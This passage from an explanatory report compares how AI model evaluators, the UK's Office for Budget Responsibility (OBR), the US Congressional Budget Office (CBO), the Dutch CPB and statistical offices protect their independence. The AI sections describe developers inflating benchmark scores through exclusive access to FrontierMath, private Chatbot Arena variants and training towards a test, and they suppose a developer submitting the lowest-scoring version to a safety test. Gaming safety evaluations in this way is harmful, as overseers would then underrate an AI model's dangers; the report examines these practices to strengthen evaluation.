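Epoch confirmed most of this soon afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, contributed technical expertise, and had access to the questions and solutions apart from a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company as its sponsor. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The agreement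 allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch had not done so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, quoted in The Decoder, admitted that the institute had made mistakes and should have pushed harder for openness, particularly towards the mathematicians.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several people who replied to the LessWrong post were unconvinced. One contributor asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept the agreement. Others worried that OpenAI could use the problems to compare experimental models, which rival companies could not do. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said that Epoch could not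 vouch for it until it had tested the model on new problems.

Those new problems caused a further dispute. Besiroglu had written as if the held-out set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then explained that OpenAI would own these 50 problems too and would see the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a proper check needed problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. He had a point, because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them, although that would be slow and expensive for problems this hard.

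On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own result for the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score matching Epoch's, and that the figure above 25 per cent came from settings that gave the model far more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before release, said that the public model was a different one, tuned for chat and other product use. The gap between the scores does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because two honest measurements could give very different scores, as in the invented example.

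The FrontierMath case offers no good evidence that OpenAI's access distorted a score. But it shows how badly an undisclosed arrangement can damage an evaluator's appearance of independence, since Epoch had to ask people to trust a verbal promise they had only just heard about. Epoch has since changed some of its practices. Its FrontierMath page now states that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions and commits to granting it uniformly and not exclusively to anyone.

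### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator turns millions of votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. Developers could test unreleased models under false names, and the operator published scores only for publicly available models.

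A company that privately tests many variants of a model can release the one with the best score and never mention the others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this private testing favoured a few large companies. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

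If a company tests *N* variants of a model and keeps the highest score, that score tends to be inflated even if the variants are equally good. A measured score is a model's true strength plus some luck in who voted and on what, so the company tends to keep the luckiest score. The expected value of the maximum of *N* scores is higher than the expected value of any one of them, as long as *N* is at least two and the scores vary.

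To check this on the real leaderboard, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The operator, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It said the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also said the researchers' simulation, which suggested a gain of about 100 points, used an arbitrary amount of variation. By Arena's own analysis, a developer that ran 50 private tests would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Arena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also noted that it had helped the developer Cohere test nine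 unreleased models in 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

The overlapping margins of error do not refute the main argument, because a company that keeps its best score is exploiting that noise. But Arena is right that new votes gradually remove this advantage, and the simulated gain of 100 points is probably much too high. The researchers report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

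New votes do not remove the advantage of having trained a model to please Arena's voters. Developers also receive prompts from the battles their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with public weights had together received less than a third. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data used to fine-tune a model from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can train towards a test's style, but weaker evidence of how much this would help on the live leaderboard.

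The operator also defended the practice in principle, saying in a statement reported by The Decoder that if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That argument is reasonable for a leaderboard that measures what people like, but it wouldn't justify the same practice in a safety test. A developer could privately test ten versions of a model for dangerous capabilities and submit whichever one happened to score lowest.

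Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private variants, for instance to three at a time. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025) adopts neither proposal, but it labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release.

### Held-out sets and the evaluator's privacy

Evaluators usually use a held-out set to detect training on a test. They keep some tasks private and compare the model's score on them with its score on similar tasks the developer could have seen. If a model solves 70 per cent of the exposed tasks and 45 per cent of equally difficult private ones, the developer has probably trained towards the test in some way.

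Small held-out sets can detect only large differences. If a model scores 25 per cent on 250 FrontierMath problems that its developer has seen, chance alone could move its score on a held-out set of 50 by about 13 percentage points in either direction. A five-point gain from training on the test would probably go unnoticed.

A held-out set can also stop being secret the first time an evaluator uses it on a closed model, because the questions pass through the developer's servers. Some developers offer to keep no record of them, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this applies to outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of unpublished puzzles that they accepted might leak. They kept the fully private set away from the company's servers.

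Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need privacy from developers, just as developers need it from evaluators. They describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each party needs something the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need to know about the training data, which the developer regards as a trade secret. The developer may want to watch the evaluator's work to check that it stays within agreed limits and handles the model securely, but doing so would reveal the test. Most proposals for secure testing protect only the developer. In one, the developer must read and approve all the evaluator's code before it runs.

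There is a serious argument for showing the developer the evaluator's methods: an evaluator that keeps them secret may miss a danger that the company's engineers could have helped it find. After the Alignment Research Center tested one of Anthropic's models in 2023, Anthropic staff read the final report and realised that they could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the evaluators' methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can provide most of this help by giving the evaluator more access and information. The evaluator would then have to rediscover some things the company already knew, but they think greater independence may be worth this extra work.

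Their answer is persuasive for test questions and scoring, where secrecy matters most. It is weaker for elicitation, because an engineer may need to see a failed attempt to notice what went wrong. An evaluator could show the developer failed attempts on practice tasks and keep the real test tasks secret.

Technical solutions are still at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues describe a demonstration using secure hardware, which shields a computation so that neither side sees the other's secrets. It could run only simple benchmarks, and the developer had to reveal the model's architecture. Alternatively, a neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This would require no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

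### The wish to be invited back

An evaluator's wish to work with the developer again can make it reluctant to criticise, and neither secrecy nor a good contract removes that wish. Brundage and colleagues warn that the prospect of hostile press coverage may also tempt evaluators to soften their conclusions. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who examine models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for legal protection.

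This pressure might lead an evaluator to leave out a task that seems likely to embarrass the company, or to accept a doubtful exclusion to avoid another argument. Nobody at the company has to ask for this, so it leaves no record. Fees add to the incentive, which is why standards for evaluators include rules on payment. Working alongside the company's staff for a long time may add to it too.

Medical researchers have measured something similar. Drug and medical device companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared these trials with others. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

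Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results for a product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 63 or 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The evidence on harms was too limited to show a difference either way. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

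The review found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were more often satisfactory at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Standard checks for bias therefore did not detect the cause of the sponsored studies' more favourable results. One possible explanation is that a sponsor can choose a question that is likely to favour its product, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative, and then run the trial rigorously. An AI developer that decides which model, risk and settings an evaluator may examine has a similar opportunity.

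These figures do not prove that sponsors bend their trials. The review concludes that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, but nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. Companies may pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which could explain some of the difference. The figure of 1.27 also does not carry over to AI, where the tests, the incentives and the meaning of a "favourable" result are all different.

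More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Results were about as likely to favour the sponsor when the full protocol was available (90 per cent) as when it was not (84 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. Publishing a protocol lets readers examine the sponsor's design choices but does not change those choices.

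## How do fiscal watchdogs work with the finance ministries they judge?

Governments have a similar problem with budget forecasts. A finance ministry has reasons to want an optimistic forecast, which leaves more room for tax cuts and spending, and it also holds much of the data needed to make a better one. Many countries have therefore created an independent fiscal institution, a public body that forecasts or assesses the public finances without the government dictating its conclusions. *The OBR*, a submission from the Resolution Foundation think tank (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), cites evidence that such bodies help to lower governments' borrowing costs.

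Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), had 55 staff in March 2026. It produces the forecasts that the government uses for its Budget, the annual statement of tax and spending plans. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise the finance ministry, only two other national watchdogs do this, in Belgium and the Netherlands. Many of the other watchdogs publish an alternative to the ministry's forecast. Because the OBR produces the government's forecast, it has to work closely with officials at the finance ministry, HM Treasury, for months on each Budget. It then judges whether that Budget meets the government's own targets for borrowing and debt.

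### A legal right to the government's information

The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gives the OBR access, at any reasonable time, to all government information it reasonably needs for its work. The OBR can also require whoever holds the information to explain it, which is useful because a spreadsheet may be hard to understand without help from the official who built it.

The *Memorandum of understanding* is a non-binding agreement on how the OBR works with the Treasury, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which collects taxes. Under the agreement, officials must not withhold information that the OBR requests, although they can negotiate over timing if the request needs new analysis. The version on the OBR's website is undated and seems to be some years old, so details may have changed.

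HMRC and DWP forecast taxes and benefits using confidential records of individual taxpayers and benefit claimants, which the OBR does not see. They start from the OBR's assumptions about the economy, and the OBR then questions the officials who did the work. The OBR is therefore checking the government's calculations for a large part of the public finances.

Departments may have reasons to withhold data from the OBR, which might show that a minister is going to miss a target or reveal the government's position in a commercial negotiation. The memorandum still requires departments to be open, and in return the OBR protects what it learns. For example, it would not publish details of an unannounced policy or an account of how a policy changed while ministers were working on it.

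If a department and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) disagree about access to information, they can take the dispute to a joint liaison group and finally to the OBR's chair and the departments' most senior civil servants, the permanent secretaries. Publicity probably does more to keep departments honest. After each forecast, the chair of the Treasury Committee typically asks the OBR in a public hearing whether any department withheld information or put undue pressure on it, so an official who refuses to provide a figure risks having the refusal raised in Parliament a few weeks later.

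Even a watchdog with a strong right of access cannot get information that doesn't exist. The OBR said it had received everything it asked for before the October 2026 Budget, but a week after that Budget it told the Treasury Committee that much of that information was not detailed enough to assess accurately (Brusnahan, 2026, *OBR*). Both statements can be true if ministers had not yet worked out the details.

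### The October 2026 Budget, step by step

The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, chooses the date of the Budget and normally gives the OBR at least ten weeks' notice. This gives the Chancellor some power over the OBR's work. In September 2022, the government announced very large tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast, and the price of government bonds fell sharply. Parliament responded in 2024 with a law known as the "fiscal lock". If a government now announces measures above a certain size without asking for an OBR assessment, the OBR must produce one anyway, except in an emergency. The Treasury's charter for the OBR, updated in February, contains the technical detail (HM Treasury, 2026).

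A new Chancellor gave nearly 13 weeks' notice of the October 2026 Budget. The foreword to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the Budget, describes the events that followed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 July | The OBR gave the incoming Chancellor an assessment of the economy and public finances |
| 31 July | The Chancellor announced the Budget date |
| 8 September | The OBR finished its economic forecast without new policies, and departments used it to forecast taxes and spending |
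| 18 September | The OBR finished its forecast of the public finances without new policies and sent it to the Chancellor |
| 25 September | The Treasury sent a draft package of measures |
| 2 October | The OBR returned a first estimate of what the package would do |
| 9 October | The Treasury sent the final version of the measures that could affect the economic forecast |
| 16 October | The OBR sent its final economic forecast |
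| 20 October | The OBR sent a near-final forecast of the public finances, and the Treasury returned its last decisions |
| 22 October | The OBR completed its forecast and sent the Chancellor a near-final draft of its report |
| 26 October | The OBR sent the final report |
| 28 October | The Chancellor gave the Budget speech, and the OBR's report came out |

The forecast of 18 September is the "pre-measures" forecast, which estimates what would happen to the public finances if the government announced nothing new. The Chancellor can compare it with the government's targets to see roughly how much money there is to spend or how much must be found. The OBR finished this forecast a week before it received the draft package and then made no material changes to it, except to add the effects of the new measures. Settling the forecast first makes it harder for anyone to adjust it later to fit a favoured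 policy. The OBR may reopen it only in exceptional circumstances.

Forecasts of the economy and of the public finances depend on each other, so the OBR usually works in rounds. Under the memorandum, it sends every pre-measures round to the Chancellor. It shared two before its March *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), but only one in October, at the Treasury's request. The Treasury also asked for a longer gap between the completed economic forecast and publication, to give ministers more time for decisions. The OBR agreed because the gap would also give it more time to examine those decisions. Sharing fewer rounds leaves less to leak and gives ministers fewer chances to respond to a forecast that is still changing. The foreword discloses both changes and who requested them, so that readers can judge them.

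### How the OBR challenges a policy costing

A policy costing is an estimate of what a tax or spending measure will cost or raise. The government prepares the costing, and the OBR scrutinises it and decides whether to certify it.

Suppose the Treasury wants to raise a duty from £10 to £12 per unit on a product that sells 100 million units a year (the figures are invented). The duty currently brings in £1,000 million. If people kept buying the same amount, the increase would raise another £200 million. But some people will buy less, and the costing depends heavily on how many.

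| Fall in purchases | Units sold | Revenue at £12 | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | £1,200 million | £200 million |
| 5% | 95 million | £1,140 million | £140 million |
| 10% | 90 million | £1,080 million | £80 million |

An HMRC official might propose 5 per cent, based on the last time the duty rose. The OBR might reply that buyers can now get the product more easily from abroad, and ask for evidence or a different assumption. HMRC would then revise the costing or defend it. Such exchanges are routine. In October 2026, the OBR asked for changes to many of the draft costings, or for more information about them. It does this in confidence because ministers haven't announced the measures, so it cannot openly ask outside experts about a particular plan.

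Some measures also affect the wider economy, and ministers like to claim that their policies will increase growth. Departments can present their evidence to the OBR, but the OBR decides what to include. Under its published rule, it adjusts its forecast for a policy's effect on the economy's productive capacity only if the effect is reasonably certain and expected to reach at least 0.1 per cent by the final year. For example, the OBR thought that the Employment Rights Act 2025 would probably reduce capacity, but considered the size of the effect too uncertain to include. Under rules like these, ministers get neither credit nor blame for small or speculative effects.

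The three members of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee make all the final judgments in the forecast. If they disagree with a costing, they say so publicly and can use a different figure. The government can publish its own figure and even dissociate itself from the whole forecast. The OBR cannot block a measure, and the law does not allow it to analyse alternatives or comment on whether a policy is a good idea.

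A costing can also arrive too late for the OBR to certify. In October 2026, the government made small changes to one measure after the certification deadline. The OBR had no concerns about the method but could not certify the result, so it used the government's estimate, said so, and promised to return to it at the next forecast. The government also changed two measures after the economic forecast was final, but the OBR judged that including those changes would have made only a small difference.

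A government with a doubtful costing could gain by submitting it too late for the OBR to certify. The Chancellor can still announce the measure, the government's number still goes into the forecast, and the only immediate penalty is a sentence in the OBR's report. Nothing suggests that the October costing was late for this reason, but the OBR will not review it again until after the Budget debate.

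The Chancellor needs to see the OBR's report before publication to write an accurate speech. The Treasury therefore asks in writing for a near-final draft, which goes to a named list of people. Officials may point out factual errors, but the OBR does not invite comments on its wording or conclusions. If OBR staff think a message from a department breaks this rule, or might appear to, the OBR's non-executive members review it in the two weeks after publication. Those members can raise any concerns with the Treasury's permanent secretary or the Treasury Committee.

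### The contact log

The OBR also publishes a log of its contacts with politicians. The idea goes back at least to December 2010, when the House of Lords was debating the bill that created the OBR in law and an amendment would have required a public record of all the OBR's meetings with the Chancellor and other ministers. Robert Chote, then the OBR's chair, wrote to Lord Barnett promising to publish a list of contacts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Bill [HL]* (2010). The OBR's *Working with government* explains that it is open about these dealings so that nobody has cause to question its independence. A framework document from HM Treasury (2019) also requires the OBR to be independent "and perceived as such".

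The log covers "substantive" contact with ministers, their special advisers (political appointees) and their private offices (the civil servants who manage a minister's daily work). The OBR also includes contact with opposition MPs. It seems to count even minor contact as substantive. Two of the first entries in its *Log of substantive contact* (2020), which covers 14 July to 24 November of that year, are emails from the Chancellor's office about when the forecast might come out.

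Each entry in the log gives a date, the people or offices involved, the type of contact and a brief summary. On 16 September 2020, for instance, the log lists a meeting between the Chancellor, Treasury officials and the OBR, summarised as "Introductory meeting between Richard Hughes and the Chancellor". Hughes, the OBR's new chair, was about to begin his first Budget season judging the Chancellor's plans. On the same day, the OBR emailed the Chancellor and officials a note on its first economic forecast. The log does not include what Hughes or the Chancellor said about the forecast.

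The OBR publishes the log on the same day as its forecast. The log for 26 November 2025 to 2 March 2026, for example, came out on 3 March. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to object to a contact while the OBR is still preparing the forecast, but MPs have it in time to question the OBR afterwards. The log also names the advisers and senior officials who saw the draft report early.

The log's largest omission is contact with officials outside ministers' private offices. The OBR held dozens of meetings with departments to challenge their forecasts before the October 2026 Budget, and its staff held many more. If someone persuaded the OBR to make a generous assumption about a tax, it could well have happened in one of these meetings, and the log would not show it. The OBR has a reasonable case for leaving them out, because a list of every technical conversation would be very long and people mainly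 suspect political interference. But this means the log protects readers much better against private lobbying by ministers than against persuasion by officials.

A log summarising contacts can also become a substitute for fuller disclosure. In December 2025, the Chancellor was asked in a parliamentary question to publish two months of her correspondence with the OBR's chair. A Treasury minister replied by pointing to the log (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2025).

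### Is the OBR too close to the Treasury?

Critics who doubt the OBR's independence can point to several ties to government. In 2010, before the Act, an interim OBR worked inside the Treasury with staff on loan from it. The OBR now has its own office and staff, but it recruits from a small pool of economists who understand British public finances, and many of them have worked in government. Hughes had once been the Treasury's director of fiscal policy.

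The Treasury and the OBR also share economic models. Under HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a joint group meets twice a year to oversee six sets of models, including the main one for forecasting the economy. Each side can run them independently and build its own extensions. The OBR considers its judgments more important than the models, because forecasters adjust model results using recent data and other evidence. Sharing a model makes disagreements easier to trace, since both sides can see which assumption changed the answer. But if a shared model leaves something out, neither side may notice. When the two signed the agreement, the OBR had no direct access to the Treasury platform that runs the model for estimating how taxes affect people's willingness to work, so it had to ask for results and agree the timing and resources.

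The OBR also depends on the Treasury for funding and everyday services. According to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), the OBR is funded through the Treasury's budget, uses a Treasury computer network (with its files kept separate), and buys payroll, accounting and personnel services from the Treasury. Providing these services itself would be expensive for a body of 55 people. Funding is the most worrying of these ties because a ministry could cut the budget of a watchdog that annoyed it. The OBR now has a settlement of about £6.4 million a year until 2027-28, which makes such a cut harder, although inflation will reduce the settlement's value.

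The Treasury also writes the charter that contains the government's fiscal targets and guidance for the OBR. This may be the most important tie, because the OBR must base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, even when experience suggests that the government won't carry it out. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) points out that this lets a Chancellor meet the government's debt target with promises of later action and never act on them, because the target year keeps moving into the future. The OBR can warn readers about this, but it must still apply the rule as written in its official verdict.

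The Treasury recruits the three members of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee, but the MPs on the Treasury Committee must consent to each appointment and dismissal. The OBR also has non-executive members, whose duties include judging whether it has acted with complete discretion and impartially. The OBR nominates them and the Chancellor appoints them, so both help choose the people who check their relationship. In November 2026, the Chancellor approved two new non-executive members, Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin (ABC Money, *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board*, 2026).

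External reviews of the OBR have mostly been favourable. The Act requires one at least every five years, and the OBR summarises the results on its website. Kevin Page, formerly Canada's parliamentary budget officer, found in 2014 that the OBR had reduced perceptions of bias in official forecasts. A 2020 OECD review concluded that it had also reduced actual bias, but identified risks to its effectiveness. In 2025, Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch fiscal institution, concluded that the OBR had come through five difficult years stronger, and made 11 recommendations, some of them on protecting its independence. The OBR says it has carried those out. The Treasury's chief economic adviser led another review in 2015, which was therefore not independent of the department the OBR judges.

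The non-executive members of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) choose its external reviewers, and reviewers who have run similar institutions are likely to be sympathetic. The OBR's forecasting record is therefore a useful independent check. If closeness to the Treasury made the OBR too optimistic, its forecasts should be more optimistic than outside forecasts. Over 12 years, its forecasts of growth and borrowing were about as accurate as the average outside forecast. Its forecasts for 2023-24, made two and five years ahead, overestimated growth and underestimated borrowing, but so did the outside forecasts. This is fairly good evidence against a large bias specific to the Treasury's influence. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, and the official forecast may influence outside forecasters.

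The OBR's own assurances are weaker evidence of its independence. Its March and October 2026 reports contain the same sentence denying any pressure to change its conclusions. The sentence would be little evidence on its own, but the committee's members know that MPs may ask them about it in public.

### The dispute over the November 2025 Budget

The OBR's arrangements faced their hardest test in November 2025. Over the summer, the OBR had reviewed its forecast for productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour, and it eventually cut expected underlying productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent a year. Lower productivity growth normally means lower tax revenue. Journalists heard about the review, and City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy* reported that the revisions were likely to contribute to a £30 billion shortfall in the public finances.

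Higher inflation and wages increased expected tax revenue and offset the effect of lower productivity, so the completed forecast showed the public finances only modestly worse before new policies. The OBR knew this but did not correct the much more dramatic speculation, because its forecast was confidential until Budget day.

On 26 November, the OBR's report became available online a couple of hours early because its website was set up incorrectly. Outsiders could open the document before Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, had given her speech. The OBR's non-executive members investigated within days, with technical help from Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre. They called it the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history. The Centre's longer investigation, published in February 2026, confirmed the cause and found many more successful attempts to open the report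 early. There was no sign that anyone at the OBR had released it deliberately.

Two days after the Budget, Hughes wrote to the Treasury Committee about the other problem and set out how the forecast had changed from round to round. The final pre-measures forecast, which went to the Treasury on 31 October, had the government meeting its main target with £4.2 billion to spare. On 4 November, Reeves had given a speech that prepared the public for tax rises and drew attention to weak productivity. Opponents accused her of making the situation sound worse than she knew it to be, which she denied. The margin was less than half the March figure, and it did not yet allow for some policies the government had already decided on.

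Hughes resigned on 1 December and took responsibility for the failure of the website. The timing led some people to suspect another reason. Two days later, an MP asked in the Commons whether anyone had pressed him to go, according to *OBR*, Westminster Brief's record of the debate. The MP also said that the Treasury's permanent secretary had approved the publication of the forecast figures, which makes it less likely that Hughes had acted without the Treasury's knowledge. The security failure was serious enough to explain his departure. Still, the episode exposed a gap in the protections for the OBR's chair, because MPs can veto a dismissal but not a resignation, even one made under pressure.

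The Treasury then took more than six months to nominate a successor, and Parliament's power to veto an unsuitable candidate gave it no way to speed up the nomination. The two remaining members led the OBR until MPs approved Jonathan Haskel as chair in July 2026. The Treasury Committee warned that a future committee would be entitled to ignore a Treasury request to move quickly.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had kept a separate website partly to demonstrate its independence, but a small organisation could not match the government's security. The Treasury therefore published the OBR's March 2026 report for it on the government's own site. This was sensible, but the OBR now relies on the government to release reports that may embarrass it.

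The OBR does not intend to publish the history of its forecast rounds again in normal circumstances, because it wants to develop its forecasts in private. This is reasonable, because early figures can move markets and forecasters may become reluctant to change their minds if every revision will be public. But confidentiality protected the forecast badly in 2025, when some people were talking to journalists and the OBR was not. The government set up a review of the leaks and published it in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2026). The OBR also became more guarded about its timetable. It had published its *November 2025 forecast timetable* (2025) ten weeks before that Budget, but in *Autumn 2026 forecast date announced* (2026) it said that it would give the details only on Budget day.

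The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR on 12 December 2025 and reported the following September. It rejected calls for fundamental reform in *Don't shoot the messenger* (Treasury Committee, 2026), which announced its findings. The MPs thought many of those calls came from people who wanted the government to be able to spend more. They believed the OBR's forecasts had become so powerful because Chancellors had left themselves such small margins against their own targets that a small revision could force a tax rise. They recommended an additional ten-year forecast that would not affect the current targets, and asked the government to make time for a parliamentary debate on the OBR's report about long-term risks. They also wanted the new Chancellor to defend the OBR's independence clearly and regularly.

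### Confidential estimates in Washington and The Hague

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) works for the legislature instead of the finance ministry. Since the 1970s, it has estimated what bills would cost, and it must now do so for nearly every bill that a full committee of Congress approves. Committee staff often ask earlier for a rough estimate of a draft or just an idea. The CBO answers informally and keeps its answer confidential as long as the proposal is not public. Staff can then change the draft and ask again. Once a committee approves the bill, the CBO publishes a formal estimate.

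This early feedback helps legislators find expensive mistakes before they commit to a bill. It also lets them design a law around the way its cost is measured. Congress wrote its 2017 tax law so that most of the cuts for individuals would expire after 2025, which helped keep the official cost within its budget rules. Many of the law's supporters expected a later Congress to extend the cuts. The estimators correctly measured the cost of the bill as written, but their estimate was a poor guide to what the policy would cost if it continued.

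The CBO serves both main parties, so no single client controls its work the way a ministry might. However, congressional leaders appoint its director, and either chamber can remove the director by majority vote. Like the OBR, the CBO protects itself partly by making no policy recommendations.

The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) makes the government's forecasts and has costed party manifestos before national elections since 1986, when three parties took part. A party that wants a costing sends its proposals to the CPB in confidence. The CPB's economists ask for details, work out the effects and send back provisional results, and the party can alter its plans in response. The CPB then publishes the results for all participating parties together, using the same economic baseline for each.

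Because the CPB uses the same method for every party, it is difficult for it to favour one without the others noticing, and voters can compare the parties' plans on the same basis. Participation is voluntary, and some parties stay out, including Geert Wilders' Party for Freedom, which has declined several times. Dutch critics complain that parties choose measures that score well in the CPB's models over measures whose benefits the models capture poorly. The confidential rounds make this easier because a party can see how each change affects its results.

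Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), may not assess the opposition's policies, because the law confines it to those of the current government. In 2013, the government refused a request from the opposition Labour Party to have the OBR check its manifesto. As a result, ministers get months of private feedback from the OBR that their rivals cannot get. A service for all parties would be fairer, but it would bring the OBR into election campaigns, where a party that disliked its results might attack it.

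The CPB is formally part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, so it looks less independent on paper than the OBR. It has still kept a strong reputation, partly because it has long published results that displease both governments and opposition parties. A body's formal position is therefore a poor guide to whether it can reach its own conclusions.

### The OECD's principles for fiscal institutions

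In 2014, the OECD adopted 22 principles for independent fiscal institutions. They start from the premise that a government will know more than its watchdog, however well the watchdog is funded. Under the principles, the law should therefore guarantee the watchdog full and timely access to relevant information, including the methods and assumptions behind the budget. If necessary, a memorandum of understanding should reinforce this guarantee. The law should also define any restrictions on access, for example to protect taxpayers' privacy.

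Under other principles, governments should choose an institution's leaders for their competence and without regard to party, and the institution should hire its own staff and decide what to work on within its mandate. It should have enough money for its tasks, preferably committed for several years at a time. It should not be responsible for making policy, because even appearing to take sides could damage it. It should publish its reports in its own name, with the data and methods behind them, and arrange for outside experts to evaluate its work.

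The OBR does well on access to information, published methods and outside evaluation, and it has done better on funding since its multi-year settlement. It is weaker where the Treasury still controls something it needs, such as the nomination of a new chair. The principles also call for a formal schedule of release dates for major reports, coordinated with the government's own. The OBR only partly meets this because the Chancellor picks the release date of its main forecast.

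The principles contain a general duty to be transparent but do not specifically require a log of contacts with ministers, so the OBR's log goes beyond the principles. A government could still influence a forecast through officials whose meetings the log leaves out.

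## How do statistical offices keep governments from shaping or previewing the figures?

Statisticians have to make judgments even when they measure something that has already happened, such as last month's unemployment. They must decide whether someone who has stopped looking for work counts as unemployed, how to allow for people who didn't answer the survey, and when to publish the result. Governments care about these choices because voters judge ministers partly by the figures. A change of method can also move a lot of money, because many pensions, benefits and debt payments rise with an official measure of inflation.

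Statistical offices rely mainly on professional independence, the rule that statisticians choose the methods, content and release date on professional grounds, even if they work in a minister's department.

### Who decides the method, the content and the date

In Britain, the Office for National Statistics produces the best-known figures, such as inflation and GDP, but many others come from statisticians inside ministries. Both follow the third and current edition of the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), under which statisticians decide methods, content and timing with the approval of the chief statistician or head of profession in their organisation. At the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, for example, the chief statistician decides what goes into each release and when it appears, according to the department's *Statement of code compliance*.

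A statistician who worries about interference can ask the National Statistician for advice, and must report serious concerns about meeting the Code to the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation. That office can remove a statistic's official accreditation. Both the office and the largest producer of statistics, the ONS, are part of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS. An independent review found "misunderstanding and confusion" about the relationship, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government response to the independent review of the UK Statistics Authority*.

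A government that controlled release dates could hold back a bad figure until after an election or bring a good one forward. Under the Code, producers should publish a calendar covering the next 12 months, give the exact date and time four weeks ahead where possible, and explain any change. A minister who wanted a delay would therefore need a statistician to agree to it and explain it publicly. The release must also exclude ministers' statements.

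The European Statistics Code of Practice has similar rules. Its current version dates from November 2017, according to the Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *Code of practice of European Statistics* (2017). According to Statistics Poland's *The European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), the first of its 16 principles covers freedom from political and other outside pressure over methods, data sources and the timing of releases. Under the code, governments should choose the heads of statistical offices for their professional competence alone. The law should list the grounds for removing them, and those grounds must not compromise their professional independence.

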